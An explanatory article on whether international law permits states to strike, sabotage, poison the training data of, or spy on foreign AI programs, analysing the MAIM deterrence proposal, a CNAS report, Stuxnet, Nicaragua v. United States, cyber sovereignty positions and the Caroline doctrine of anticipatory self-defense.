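# International law on preventive force and sabotage against foreign AI programs

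## Proposals to attack foreign AI programs and the law they meet

International law on preventive force deals with whether one state may attack another to stop a danger that has not yet arrived. Governments and lawyers have argued over this question in relation to armies gathering near borders and, since Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, nuclear facilities. Strategists now raise it about AI programs, meaning the efforts of states or companies to build advanced AI, including their data centers, chips, power supply, data, models and staff. They worry about superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly all cognitive tasks. The first state to build it might be able to dominate every other state, or its developers might lose control of it and be unable to stop it from acting against their wishes. A government that believed either outcome was near would have a motive to cripple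 the program first, by open attack or by sabotage. Sabotage here means deliberately damaging or degrading the program by physical or cyber means, usually in secret.

The United Nations Charter of 1945 forbids states to use force against one another, except in self-defense or when the UN Security Council authorizes it. A missile strike on a foreign data center falls under this ban, so its legality depends on whether an exception applies. Much of what strategists discuss is harder to classify, such as corrupting a dataset, which breaks no equipment, or issuing a public warning, which does no damage.

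### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

The best-known account of such attacks is *Superintelligence Strategy* (March 2025), by Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit; Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google; and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. They call the situation they foresee "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", or MAIM. The term echoes mutual assured destruction, the Cold War condition in which neither nuclear superpower could strike first without being destroyed in return.

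The argument starts from the position of a state that has fallen behind in AI. If the leading state loses control of its AI, everyone's survival is at risk. If it keeps control and the AI is powerful enough, it gains what Hendrycks and colleagues call a strategic monopoly: it could neutralize other states' nuclear deterrents and dictate terms to them. The trailing state loses either way, so they expect it to disable the leading project rather than wait. They also expect it to succeed. Nobody can currently defend an above-ground data center against hypersonic missiles. Burying one would take three to five times as long as ordinary construction, push the total cost into the hundreds of billions, and still leave the project open to hackers and disloyal insiders. A government that understands this will assume that rivals would wreck its own bid for monopoly, and will hold back. On this view,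 the stalemate can form without a treaty as long as states share this understanding of the situation.

"Superintelligence Strategy" describes an escalation ladder that starts with espionage. The next step is covert sabotage, which degrades a model's training so that the finished system performs poorly. The paper compares this to Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium enrichment equipment. Then come overt cyberattacks on a data center's cooling or on nearby power plants, followed by physical strikes on data centers, and finally a wider conflict in which states threaten assets unrelated to AI. The paper says some leaders may contemplate physical strikes but calls them "likely unnecessary".

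The MAIM ladder ranks these acts by how visible they are and whether they use code or explosives. Neither criterion is a legal dividing line, since the law judges a use of force mainly by its scale and effects. A cyber operation that burns out a power plant may therefore be legally closer to a bombing than to the theft of a model, even though the ladder puts it below the "kinetic threshold". Secrecy does not make an operation lawful, though it does make it harder to prove.

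Hendrycks and his co-authors present MAIM as a description of the default regime, which exists whether or not anyone chooses it. They say it "already describes the strategic picture" that AI superpowers face, and cite as precedent that the United States considered crippling China's nuclear program in the early 1960s. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), likewise treats the argument as a forecast that countries will forcibly stop their rivals. A forecast breaks no law, but the Hendrycks paper also gives advice. It suggests that states could improve their ability to disable AI projects by cyberattack so that they don't have to resort to missiles. It recommends that each side's readiness to attack be common knowledge, and observes that the threat of attack gives states leverage to demand inspections. Deterrence of this kind works only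 if governments make credible threats, and the Charter bans threats of force as well as its use.

Some of the paper's other advice would reduce the harm. States could build large data centers far from cities and agree on ways to tell a destabilizing project from a facility that only runs consumer services. Both measures would matter legally, because almost any defense of an attack depends partly on how many people it endangers and how good the evidence behind it is.

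### Stokes's report and the reaction to it

Jacob Stokes, who worked on national security in the Obama administration, brought the idea closer to official planning with *Superpowers and AGI*. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank where Stokes is deputy head of Indo-Pacific security research, published the report on August 27, 2026. It defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that achieves human-level performance on a wide variety of tasks, a much lower bar than superintelligence. Stokes does not predict when AGI will come, but assumes that it is imminent or already exists and considers what the United States and China would do in four phases: when both are pursuing it, when one is on the verge of it, when only one has it, and when both have it.

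Its nine recommendations include a scenario exercise "to test when and how the United States might intervene" against Chinese development of AGI, and preparations to reverse engineer or steal the technology if China develops it first. According to the Futurism article *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes* (Wilkins, 2026), Stokes writes that a state that had fallen behind could sabotage the leader's systems by physical infiltration or cyberattack, that cyberattacks "might not provoke large-scale retaliation", and that conventional munitions can destroy data centers. The options include preventive strikes before China has AGI. At an online event on September 3, Stokes said that the Defense Department, the National Security Agency and other agencies should start working out what intelligence they would need to justify such steps.

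The report formally recommends studying intervention but stops short of urging it. Headlines such as The Star's *US urged to consider military strikes to stop China achieving AGI first* (2026) blurred that distinction. The report also gives reasons for caution that bear directly on any legal case for intervention. Stokes argues that AGI would not automatically give a state geopolitical dominance, because the state would still have to apply it to tasks that matter at tolerable cost, and might fail. Stokes adds that AGI does not guide China's AI community the way it guides Silicon Valley, "at least not yet". If Stokes is right, a strike meant to prevent domination would rest on a chain of guesses: that the program aims at AGI, that it will succeed, that success will yield military superiority, and that the government will use that superiority to attack.

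Critics objected to the speculation behind the proposal and the danger of war. 华侨网's *“鲁莽至极”，美智库竟提议“军事打击”中国数据中心* (2026), a commentary on a Chinese-language news site, quoted William Hartung, an arms analyst at the Project on Government Oversight in Washington. Hartung warned that strikes could start a shooting war between two nuclear-armed powers, and thought it extremely reckless to bomb data centers over what they might or might not do in future. The commentary described the targets as civilian infrastructure and accused American politicians and think-tank figures of violating the basic norms of international relations, but acknowledged that a think tank's report is not a US government decision. 看看新闻's *人工智能专家：妄言攻击中国数据中心因为美国急了* (2026), from a Chinese news outlet, reported the reaction of Peng Jiahao, a researcher at a Shanghai AI institute, under a headline that attributed the talk of attacks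 to American anxiety. These criticisms do not include a developed legal argument. In the report, Stokes makes a narrow legal claim, that China's alleged theft of American intellectual property would justify stealing AGI technology in return. Even if that claim were sound, it would not justify bombing.

*The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Burdette and Demelash, 2025) examined three scenarios and judged the probability of preventive war low in absolute terms. It found that a state would be relatively more likely to go to war to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one. A state that already leads will find it harder to claim self-defense than the frightened, second-place state usually assumed to be the attacker. In RAND Corporation simulations of AGI crises, described in *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025), participants who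 thought the first mover would gain a lasting advantage favored a more aggressive American response. Military planners already treat data centers as possible targets. Modern War Institute's *Data Center Warfare* lists sabotage, cyberattack and conventional strikes among the threats that defense planners will have to consider, and in March 2026 Iran struck Amazon data centers in the Gulf during its war.

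### Where the law on force comes from

Most international law comes from treaties and custom, since there is no world legislature. A treaty binds the states that join it. Customary law binds states generally, and it forms when they follow a practice widely and consistently in the belief that the law requires or permits it. Lawyers call that belief *opinio juris*, and a practice without it does not become law. States spy on each other constantly but seldom claim a legal right to do so, and lawyers still disagree about what that practice shows. Covert sabotage is a harder case, because it is hard to argue that a government has claimed an operation was lawful when it denies the operation.

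A few rules of international law, called peremptory norms, rank above the rest, and no treaty, consent between other states or excuse can set them aside. The bans on genocide and slavery are standard examples. The International Law Commission, the UN expert body that studies and drafts international law, put the prohibition of aggression on its list of these norms in 2022. Lawyers disagree about whether minor uses of force breach a peremptory norm or only serious ones do, but this hardly matters for a large attack on an AI program. A treaty between two governments could not make it lawful for them to bomb a third state's data centers.

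The central text is Article 2(4) of the UN Charter, which binds all 193 UN members and is largely mirrored in customary law. It says that members "shall refrain in their international relations from the threat or use of force". Most states and scholars take "force" to mean armed force or something with comparable effects, and not economic pressure. The drafters rejected a Brazilian proposal to include economic measures. The article covers force "against the territorial integrity or political independence of any state ...". The last clause leaves little room for some lawyers' argument that the ban doesn't cover a quick raid that seizes no land and topples no government. Britain made a similar argument after its navy swept mines from Albanian waters in 1946, and the International Court of Justice rejected it in 1949. A missile strike on a data center in China is a use of force against China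 even if a private company owns the building.

Article 51 of the UN Charter says that nothing in the Charter shall impair "the inherent right of individual or collective self-defence if an ...". "Collective" means that other states may help the victim if it asks them to. The right lasts until the Security Council has taken the measures needed to restore peace, and a state that relies on it must report to the Council immediately. The phrase "if an armed attack occurs" is the hardest to interpret. The International Court of Justice limits armed attacks to the gravest uses of force, so a state can suffer an unlawful use of force and still have no right to respond with force.

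The same words, read literally, also require the attack to have begun. Many states nevertheless accept anticipatory self-defense, which is force against an armed attack that is imminent but has not started, and they usually cite the nineteenth-century *Caroline* standard. Far fewer governments have defended preventive force, which is used against a danger that may arise later, when no attack is under way or imminent. Bombing a data center because of what a future AI might enable looks like preventive force. Anyone defending it must show either that the danger is more imminent than it appears or that the law should change.

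The other exception is authorization by the Security Council. Under Chapter VII of the Charter, the Council may find a threat to peace and authorize states to use force against it. It can do so before the danger becomes an attack, which ordinary self-defense does not allow. But a decision needs nine of fifteen votes and no veto from the five permanent members, which include the United States and China. Advocates of a treaty on superintelligence hope states will agree to measures that the Council is unlikely to order. A government may also invite foreign forces onto its own territory, and if its consent is valid, there is no breach.

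### Courts, and a second body of law

The International Court of Justice is the UN's main court, and its judgments and advisory opinions carry great weight in this field. But it can decide a dispute only between states that have consented. A state may consent for a single case, through a treaty clause, or by a standing declaration accepting the Court's jurisdiction in advance. Of the Security Council's five permanent members, only Britain now has such a declaration in force. The People's Republic of China has never made one, and the United States withdrew its own in the 1980s after Nicaragua sued it for mining harbors and arming rebels.

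The United States had excluded disputes under multilateral treaties such as the Charter from its consent to the Court's jurisdiction, so the judges decided Nicaragua's claims under customary law, which they held to exist alongside the Charter. In 1986 they ruled for Nicaragua on most points, but the United States refused to comply. When Nicaragua asked the Security Council to call for compliance, the United States vetoed the resolution. A Chinese or American claim over a bombed data center might never reach a judge. The law would then operate mainly through whether other governments condemned the attack, imposed sanctions, or kept quiet.

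International law has separate rules for when a state may start using force and for how it must fight once an armed conflict exists. The first set, *jus ad bellum*, consists mostly of the Charter rules. The second, *jus in bello* or international humanitarian law, comes largely from the Geneva Conventions of 1949, their later protocols and custom, and it binds the aggressor and the victim equally. A strike can therefore be lawful under one set and unlawful under the other. A state that attacks without justification but hits only a legitimate military target at night, when the building is empty, has broken the Charter but may have obeyed humanitarian law. If a state acting in genuine self-defense flattens a residential district to reach a server hall, it has violated humanitarian law even though the Charter may have allowed it to use force.

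### Five operations and two settings

Five hypothetical operations cover the range of acts that strategists discuss. Each description gives the effect and omits the method, because the legal analysis depends mostly on the effect.

1. **The declared threat.** A government announces that it will destroy any foreign training run above a set size. A training run is the long computation that produces an AI model. Nothing has yet happened to anyone's equipment.
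2. **The corrupted data.** A state secretly corrupts a rival program's training data. The finished model performs badly, but no equipment breaks and nobody is hurt.
3. **The wrecked equipment.** A cyber operation destroys power or cooling equipment at a data center, and work there stops.
4. **The missile strike.** A missile hits a data center and kills twelve members of staff.
5. **The killed scientist.** Agents of a foreign state kill the program's chief scientist. The data center and the models are untouched.

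In all five cases, the two states are at peace beforehand, the program is on the rival's own territory, the rival has not consented, and the Security Council has authorized nothing. The cases of corrupted data, wrecked equipment and a missile strike correspond to steps on the MAIM ladder, and the declared threat represents MAIM adopted as a government's public policy. The case of the killed scientist is based on the history of nuclear programs, in which assassins have repeatedly targeted Iranian physicists and engineers.

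The reason for an operation matters as well as the operation itself, and each operation can take place in either of two settings. In the **dominance setting**, the rival is close to a decisive military advantage but has no plan to attack anyone. This makes self-defense harder to claim, because the acting state can point to the rival's capability but not to any intention to attack. In the **loss-of-control setting**, the rival's developers are about to lose control of their system. No government intends an attack here either, but the system could cause harm without any further decision by the rival, and the harm could fall on the rival's own people as well.

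Both settings assume facts that a real government would have to find out. In the CNAS report, Stokes allows that the emergence of AGI might be neither distinct nor observable. If so, officials deciding whether to strike might not be able to tell which setting they were in, or whether they were in either.

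## When sabotage counts as force, intervention or a breach of sovereignty

Three rules of international law bear on a peacetime attack on a foreign AI program, and each has its own threshold. The ban on the use of force has the highest. Non-intervention, the rule against coercing another state in matters it is free to decide for itself, comes next. Sovereignty, a state's exclusive authority over its own territory, has the lowest, but governments disagree about whether an operation that is neither force nor intervention can breach it. The missile strike crosses the highest threshold, and wrecking the equipment probably does too. Lawyers disagree most about corrupting the data.

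### The scale-and-effects test

Lawyers judge how serious a use of force is with a test from Nicaragua's case against the United States. The United States had armed and trained the contras, rebels who were fighting the Nicaraguan government. It argued that it was defending El Salvador, where rebels were receiving weapons from Nicaragua. The judges therefore had to decide whether a state commits an armed attack by supplying weapons to rebels.

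In *Military and Paramilitary Activities in and against Nicaragua* (1986), the International Court of Justice held that only "the most grave forms of the use of force" are armed attacks. The Court looked to an operation's "scale and effects" to distinguish an armed attack from a mere frontier incident. It found that arming and training the contras was a use of force, though not an armed attack, and that funding them was unlawful intervention but not a use of force.

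A state whose injury falls in the gap between a use of force and an armed attack can complain to the Security Council, cut off relations or take non-forcible countermeasures. Finland has defended the distinction on the ground that the Charter exists to prevent armed activities from escalating, according to the national positions collected in CCDCOE's *Use of force*. (The CCDCOE is the NATO Cooperative Cyber Defence Centre of Excellence, a research center in Estonia.)

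The United States denies that there is a gap between a use of force and an armed attack. In its view, any illegal use of force can trigger self-defense, and the victim's response need only be necessary and proportionate. *Cyberspace and the Jus ad Bellum* (Schmitt and Pakkam, 2024) reviewed what governments have published on cyber operations and found no other state that takes this position. According to ComplexDiscovery's *NATO allies converge on the law of cyber operations*, the State Department's acting legal adviser acknowledged in April 2024 that many states distinguish the two thresholds. The American doctrine makes it easier for the United States to answer sabotage of its data centers with force. It would equally let China answer American sabotage with missiles, and the United States could hardly object to a reading of the Charter that it has defended for decades.

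The missile strike is a use of force on any view, and probably an armed attack as well. No court has set a minimum number of deaths for an armed attack. In 2003 the International Court of Justice did not rule out that the mining of a single warship could qualify. In 2005 the Eritrea-Ethiopia Claims Commission held that clashes between small border units were not armed attacks, even when soldiers died. But firing a missile at a building deep inside another country and killing twelve people is much more deliberate than an unplanned clash between border patrols, so the state that was hit would have a strong claim to self-defense.

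### Cyber operations that break, disable or cost money

The Charter's drafters did not have computers in mind, so lawyers have had to extend the test. Experts convened by the CCDCOE published the *Tallinn Manual* in 2013 and an expanded version, *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, in 2017. Neither binds any state. The experts applied the Court's scale-and-effects test for armed attacks to the lower threshold of uses of force. Under their approach, a cyber operation is a use of force if its scale and effects are comparable to those of a non-cyber use of force. Schmitt and Pakkam report that no state has objected to this approach and that many have adopted it.

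The Tallinn experts listed factors that governments would probably weigh when deciding whether an operation that injures nobody and breaks nothing is a use of force. These include how severe the effects are, how quickly and directly they follow, how deeply the operation penetrates the target's systems, and whether it has a military character. Only severity can settle the question by itself. Governments have since chosen different factors from the list and added their own, so there is no agreed formula.

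Governments largely agree that a cyber operation can count as force if it causes physical damage. Israel's example is hacking a railway's controls to make trains collide, and Poland's is permanent and significant damage to a power plant. The United States compares the physical damage with what a bomb or missile would have done. On this approach, a state that burns out a data center's transformers or chillers through their control software has used force, just as if it had blown them up. Many governments specify "significant" or "extensive" damage, so one ruined pump might not be enough.

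It is less clear that wrecking the equipment amounts to an armed attack. CCDCOE's *Self-defence* reports that Denmark thinks tampering with a power station's operating system could be one if it causes serious physical damage. New Zealand's example is an operation that disables a nuclear reactor's cooling and causes serious damage and loss of life. When a data center's cooling fails, the harm normally stays inside the building. The answer might change if the same operation also blacked out a nearby hospital. It might also change if the attacks were repeated, since France holds that cyberattacks too small to be armed attacks individually can become one through their accumulated effects. A state that wrecked a rival's equipment before every large training run could therefore give the rival a right to self-defense, even if no single incident would.

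States disagree about whether disabling a system without physically damaging it counts as force. Ireland would count a significant impairment of critical infrastructure as force. Italy calls the question controversial but sees an argument for this view, because modern states can lose essential services without any physical damage. Israel asks whether damage, injury or death is expected, though it leaves room to reconsider. An armed attack has a higher threshold, and according to the scenario analysis in CCDCOE's *Cyber operation against the power grid*, the lack of destruction weighs strongly against finding one. Some of the Tallinn experts would still find one if the effects on critical infrastructure were severe.

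Corrupting the data is hard to classify as force even under the broader positions. The servers still run and the buildings still have power. One product is worse, but no infrastructure has stopped functioning unless the state already relies on that product for an essential service. France comes closest to treating such an operation as force. Its 2019 position includes, among possible uses of force without physical damage, "penetrating military systems in order to compromise French defence capabilities". Corrupting a model under development for air defense might fit that description, but corrupting a commercial chatbot would not.

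A ruined training run could also cost its owner hundreds of millions of dollars. A few governments accept that economic harm alone might make a cyber operation a use of force, but they describe harm far greater than one company's failed investment. Denmark refers to a malfunction of a state's financial system, and Norway to widespread economic effects and destabilization. Finland says only that the question merits further consideration.

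The saboteur, however, may not control how far the effects spread. Australia counts the indirect consequences of a cyber operation if its planners intended or could reasonably have expected them. The corrupted-data case assumes that the model only performs badly and that nobody gets hurt. If the developers failed to notice the flaw and sold the model to hospitals or grid operators, people could die, and the state that planted the flaw would have trouble arguing that it had not foreseen this. Sabotage designed to stay undetected therefore carries a legal risk that sabotage causing an obvious failure in testing would not.

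### Stuxnet and the silence of states

Stuxnet, a worm that came to light in 2010, is a close precedent for the wrecked equipment. It made centrifuges at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant spin at damaging speeds while the operators' screens showed normal readings. Analysts estimate that it destroyed about a thousand centrifuges. Press reports attribute it to the United States and Israel, which have never officially acknowledged it.

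Michael Schmitt, who led the experts behind the first *Tallinn Manual*, told The Washington Times (2013) that they agreed unanimously that Stuxnet was an act of force but disagreed on whether it was serious enough to be an armed attack. Arms Control Law's *Stuxnet an "Act of Force" Against Iran* (2013) classifies it as an illegal use of force short of an armed attack, which entitled Iran to countermeasures but not to self-defense. Classifying Stuxnet as force is consistent with Foltz's observation, in *Stuxnet, Schmitt Analysis, and the Cyber "Use-of-Force" Debate*, that the competing legal frameworks all treat physical damage as force in almost every case.

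Article 41 of the Charter offers a counterargument, since it lists the interruption of communications among measures that do not involve armed force. Opinio Juris' *Could Deploying Stuxnet be a War Crime?* (2011) considers whether Stuxnet merely interrupted communication between a controller and a centrifuge. However, the centrifuges broke, which weakens this argument. The same commentary doubts that the United States would accept such an operation inside its own nuclear weapons plants as legal.

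Despite this agreement among lawyers, no state has formally called Stuxnet a use of force, as the American law professors Gary Corn and Eric Talbot Jensen noted in 2024 in the Lieber Institute's *Attacking Big Data*. Brazil observed more broadly in 2021 that no state was understood to have claimed that any cyberattack had violated the ban on force. One could infer that governments tolerate destructive sabotage as long as it is secret and kills nobody.

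That inference is weak because governments have other reasons to keep quiet. A victim may lack proof of who did it, may not want to reveal how much damage it suffered, or may fear that a formal accusation would create pressure to retaliate. And no state has claimed that it had a right to do what Stuxnet did. The International Court of Justice explained in 1986 that a state confirms a rule when it defends its conduct by appealing to an exception, even if the exception does not cover what it did, but whoever launched Stuxnet has offered no defense.

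In 2020 Iran's armed forces declared that a cyber operation is a use of force if it causes widespread and grave material damage to property or people. They added that the ban on force protects vital national infrastructure, whether publicly or privately owned. A government that wrecked an AI data center today could expect the victim to invoke declarations of this kind, which were rare in 2010.

### Does slowing research coerce a state?

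An operation that falls short of force can still be a prohibited intervention, but only if it uses coercion and bears on matters that the target state may decide freely (its *domaine réservé*). The Court's examples in the Nicaragua case were a state's choice of political, economic, social and cultural system and its foreign policy. A government's decision to support advanced AI research also belongs in this category, unless the state has accepted a treaty that limits such research.

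Covert sabotage is hard to classify as intervention because intervention requires coercion. On a narrow reading, one state coerces another only if it makes the other do something, or give something up, against its will. A state that secretly corrupts a rival's data demands nothing, and the rival continues with the same policy but gets worse results, perhaps without ever learning why. Kurosaki (2026) argues in *The AI Sovereignty Paradox* that covert data poisoning is not coercive, even under Britain's expansive version of the rule, because the victim's government remains free to choose its policy.

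A wider reading of coercion is possible, and British officials have encouraged it. In 2022 Suella Braverman, then attorney general, described coercion as depriving a state of its freedom of control over matters it may decide freely. If a government decides to build advanced AI and a foreign agency ruins every attempt, the government still has the choice but has lost control over the result. A single flawed model would be a much weaker case, since the developers could find the bad data and train again.

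Harm to a rival's economy does not by itself prove coercion. Nicaragua complained that the United States had ended economic aid, cut sugar imports from Nicaragua by 90 percent and then imposed a trade embargo. The Court held that none of this breached the customary rule of non-intervention. By analogy, a government that bans chip exports to slow a rival's AI research does not unlawfully coerce it. But a state that sabotages the research interferes with something that belongs to its rival, rather than withholding something of its own. Anyone who argues that corrupting the data is an unlawful intervention has to rely on this difference or on the saboteur's aim.

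The saboteur's aim is a problem for the MAIM proposal, because sabotage meant to make a rival hold back or accept inspections is an attempt to change a government's decision, which is coercion even on the narrow reading. An entirely secret operation to gain a few months is more likely to fall outside the rule against intervention, but it would not deter anyone. The missile strike and the wrecked equipment are clearer cases, because the Court regarded coercion as particularly obvious when a state intervenes by force.

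### Corn and Jensen's case for data corruption

Corn and Jensen consider whether the United States could lawfully corrupt the datasets that China uses to develop AI, or deny China access to them. They start with China's own conduct, because an unlawful act by China might justify an American response. They conclude that China's AI development is extremely unlikely to be a use of force or an imminent armed attack, so the United States cannot invoke self-defense. In most cases it is not a prohibited intervention in American affairs either, so the United States cannot justify the sabotage as a countermeasure. The operation must therefore be lawful without either justification.

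Corn and Jensen consider data poisoning unlikely to be a use of force. The long debate about how imminent a danger must be is then irrelevant, because only force needs self-defense to justify it. On non-intervention, they argue that whether corrupting data is coercive depends on the intended outcome rather than on the act itself. If the United States meant to dictate China's actions or to deprive it of a protected prerogative, the operation could be unlawful. The source of the data and its value to AI development would also matter. Finally, they compare sabotage with espionage and find no rule that makes cyber sabotage wrongful as such. A carefully designed operation might therefore cross no legal threshold, although they say they are not advocating such an operation.

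The first half of the argument is persuasive, and it counts heavily against the missile strike. Two lawyers who think the law leaves room for sabotage still conclude that a rival's AI research does not give a state the right of self-defense it would need to justify open force.

The second half of the argument is easier to challenge. Corn and Jensen cite a long history of peacetime sabotage, but a record of secret acts is poor evidence of *opinio juris*. In one of their examples, German agents blew up the Black Tom munitions depot in New York harbor in 1916, while the United States was still neutral, and a German-American claims commission held Germany liable in 1939. The commission worked under a postwar settlement, so its decision is an imperfect precedent for peacetime law, but the episode does little to show that governments regard sabotage as permitted. More importantly, the argument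 goes straight from non-intervention to its conclusion without addressing sovereignty separately, and many states would reject it for that reason.

### The dispute over sovereignty

France and the 55 members of the African Union take the strictest position. They hold that a state violates another's sovereignty merely by gaining unauthorized access to computer systems on the other's territory. On this view, an operation to corrupt data is unlawful from the moment of intrusion, even if it is precise and breaks nothing.

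Most Western governments accept that sovereignty is a rule but, like the Tallinn experts, they look for physical damage, loss of functionality or interference with inherently governmental functions. The missile strike and the wrecked equipment qualify easily. In the case of the corrupted data, the victim could argue that the model lost functionality as soon as it was trained on the bad data. But as Kurosaki points out, the victim could not show this until the flaw appeared, perhaps months or years later.

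Britain has said since 2018 that current international law contains no separate rule of sovereignty for cyber operations. If that is right, Corn and Jensen do not need the missing step, and corrupting the data is unlawful only if it amounts to intervention. The United States has not committed clearly either way. It said in 2021 that a cyber operation may violate international law "in certain circumstances". Both governments run large cyber-espionage programs that the strict French and African rule would make unlawful.

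They now also have AI programs to protect, and Kurosaki argues that this gives them a reason to favor the strict rule. If a foreign agency poisoned training data at a British laboratory, Britain would struggle to call it a breach of international law, and without a breach it could not take countermeasures. Kurosaki believes that customary law is moving toward the strict rule, and the number of states that back it supports this view. CADE's *Three nations outline cyber law views ahead of UN talks* reports that Thailand's 2025 position also treats operations below the level of force as internationally wrongful.

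The movement is less certain than a count of states suggests. Customary law depends especially on the practice of the states most affected by a rule, and the leading cyber powers have not accepted this one. A CCDCOE analysis of NATO allies' positions from early 2026, as summarized by ComplexDiscovery, found that most would treat substantial harmful effects as a breach, but not negligible ones. The corrupted data fall between the two, where the answer would depend on the operation's scope, scale, impact and severity.

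International case law gives some support to treating sovereignty as a rule. The International Court of Justice found that Britain's 1946 minesweeping had violated Albania's sovereignty, and that the United States had violated Nicaragua's by flying over its territory. In both cases foreign forces were physically present. Sending an agent into a Chinese laboratory to alter its data is therefore closer to these precedents than making the same changes by hacking from Maryland.

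Some forms of data poisoning might escape even the strict rule. Kurosaki cites a demonstration that an attacker could have poisoned portions of major AI training datasets for about $60. Such datasets are partly lists of web addresses, and anyone could buy addresses whose registration had lapsed and put new content there. The developer then downloads the bad data itself, so the attacker never enters its network. A rule against unauthorized access does not obviously apply, and the victim would have to argue from the effects of the poisoning instead.

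### Espionage

Stealing an AI model by copying its weights, the learned numbers that make up the trained model, leaves the original intact. According to The Cipher Brief, the Tallinn experts concluded that peacetime cyber espionage by states does not in itself violate international law, although the method used may. Under that approach, a state could copy a rival's weights without this counting as force, intervention or a breach of sovereignty. Under the African Union's position, it would count as at least one of these. Austria's 2024 position extends the protection of sovereignty to industrial cyber espionage.

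Kurosaki argues that stealing model weights is worse than ordinary spying because the thief gets the capability itself rather than information about it. This is a good reason to change the law but does not show that it has changed. The victim still has a working model and has lost only exclusive possession of it. The legal position changes if the intruder uses the same access to alter the training data, because any tolerance for spying does not automatically cover sabotage. Before any data is altered, a government that discovers an intruder in its AI laboratory may be unable to tell whether the intruder intends to spy or to sabotage.

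### When AI facilities are critical infrastructure

How a state classifies its data centers may affect how much protection they get under international law. Britain designated data centers as critical national infrastructure in 2024 and plans to designate them as essential services as well. These labels impose duties on operators under domestic law, and Tsvetelina van Benthem suggests in *Two nodes of interaction between AI and the obligation to respect state* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) that they may also affect how obligations based on sovereignty apply between states.

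Under the Tallinn approach, an operation violates sovereignty if it interferes with inherently governmental functions, so a state can more easily object to the poisoning of a model that a ministry uses to run air defense or pay benefits than to the poisoning of one that writes advertisements. Designating a facility as critical infrastructure could also be evidence that the state depends on it, which would matter to countries such as Ireland that count serious impairment of critical infrastructure as force. The designation cannot be conclusive, because any government could then expand its legal protection by relabeling its facilities. It also helps less with research than with services, since a designated data center may house chips training an experimental model that no hospital or ministry yet relies on.

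Van Benthem also asks whether an AI system that unintentionally harms another state's sovereignty can breach it, or whether a breach requires intent. Data poisoning raises the same question, because a state that corrupts a public dataset to damage Chinese models may also damage Indian or French models trained on it. If a breach does not require intent, India and France would also have a complaint, even if the attacking state meant to harm only China.

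### Private owners and foreign hosts

Whether a data center is privately owned makes little difference to whether sabotaging it counts as force or a breach of sovereignty, but it matters more to whether the sabotage counts as intervention. Corn and Jensen note that whether data are private or public may bear on the *domaine réservé*, the matters a state is free to decide for itself, though it has little bearing on coercion. A saboteur could argue that a company's decision to train a model is not a government's decision. That argument is easier to make about a firm that works independently, and harder to make in China, where the government has publicly set the goal of leading the world in AI by 2030.

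If an American developer trains its models in a data center in the United Arab Emirates and a third government destroys the center with a missile, the strike is a use of force against the Emirates, which may defend itself and ask others for help. The United States would find it harder to claim that it had suffered an armed attack itself. In the 2003 case about American attacks on Iranian oil platforms, the International Court of Justice held that an attack on a tanker that did not fly the American flag was not in itself an attack on the United States, regardless of who owned the ship. A data center on foreign soil is in a similar position, although American deaths or an American military installation inside it would strengthen the American claim.

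Sabotage that corrupts data can wrong two states at once, even if it causes no physical damage. The state where the computers are located can complain of an intrusion into systems on its territory. The state behind the AI program may have a separate complaint, because, as a contributor to the Cyber Policy Portal observes, governments increasingly keep their own data on foreign cloud servers and may have legitimate sovereign interests in it there. If the sabotage spoiled a model that the American government needed for its own functions, the United States could argue that the operation interfered with those functions even though every affected machine was in the Emirates.

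The host's consent would therefore remove only the host's own complaint. If the Emirates allowed a foreign agency to enter a data center on its soil, it could no longer say that the entry violated its sovereignty, but it could not waive the American complaint. Without that consent, an attacker would have to justify using force against a country that was merely renting out space, and nothing the American developer was building would make the Emirates responsible for an armed attack.

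## Self-defense before an attack has happened

A state that bombs a foreign data center without Security Council approval will probably have to plead self-defense. Training an AI model is not an attack, so the state must argue that it may defend itself before an attack happens. Lawyers who make that argument usually start with the burning of the American steamboat Caroline in 1837.

### The *Caroline*

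In December 1837, rebels against British rule in Canada occupied an island on the Canadian side of the Niagara River and shelled the mainland. Sympathetic Americans used a steamer, the *Caroline*, to bring them supplies and weapons from the New York shore. On the night of December 29, Canadian militia under British authority crossed the river, set the ship on fire and let the current carry it over Niagara Falls. The raid probably killed one American (Waxman, 2018, *The 'Caroline' Affair in the Evolving International Law of Self-Defense*). The United States protested that Britain had attacked a neutral country. British officials answered that the American authorities were unable or unwilling to stop the threat from their side of the river.

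In 1841 the American secretary of state, Daniel Webster, wrote that to justify the raid Britain would have to show a necessity of self-defense that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". It would also have to show that the raiders had done "nothing unreasonable or excessive". Lord Ashburton, the British envoy, accepted this test in 1842 but maintained that the raid had met it. The two governments left that disagreement unresolved and went on to settle their border disputes.

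Webster's formula mattered less at the time than it does now, because states could still lawfully go to war. Forcese, in *Banning War*, a chapter of a history of the affair, describes self-defense in that period as a political excuse for force that would have been legal if a government had scaled it up to a full war. Once states began to outlaw war, notably in the Kellogg-Briand Pact of 1928, a government that used force needed a legal exception. In 1938 the British lawyer Robert Jennings credited the *Caroline* case with turning self-defense into a legal doctrine. After the Second World War, the Nuremberg tribunal used Webster's words to reject the claim that Germany had invaded Norway in self-defense.

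The raid is an odd precedent for striking first, since the rebels had been firing on Canada for weeks. Forcese calls its use in debates about anticipatory self-defense "astonishing", and Waxman agrees and admits making the same mistake. The formula gets its authority from the courts and governments that later adopted it. It is also very hard to satisfy if read strictly. *Taming the Doctrine of Pre-Emption* (Deeks, 2015) cites the political scientist Michael Doyle, who found virtually no use of force in history that meets it.

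### "If an armed attack occurs"

Lawyers disagree about which words of Article 51 matter most. Some read "if an armed attack occurs" as a condition, so that there is no right of self-defense without an attack. Others stress the phrase "inherent right" and argue that the Charter left intact the older customary right, which already covered the imminent attacks described in Webster's formula. Stephen Schwebel, the American judge who dissented in Nicaragua's case in 1986, also denied that Article 51 had eliminated the customary right.

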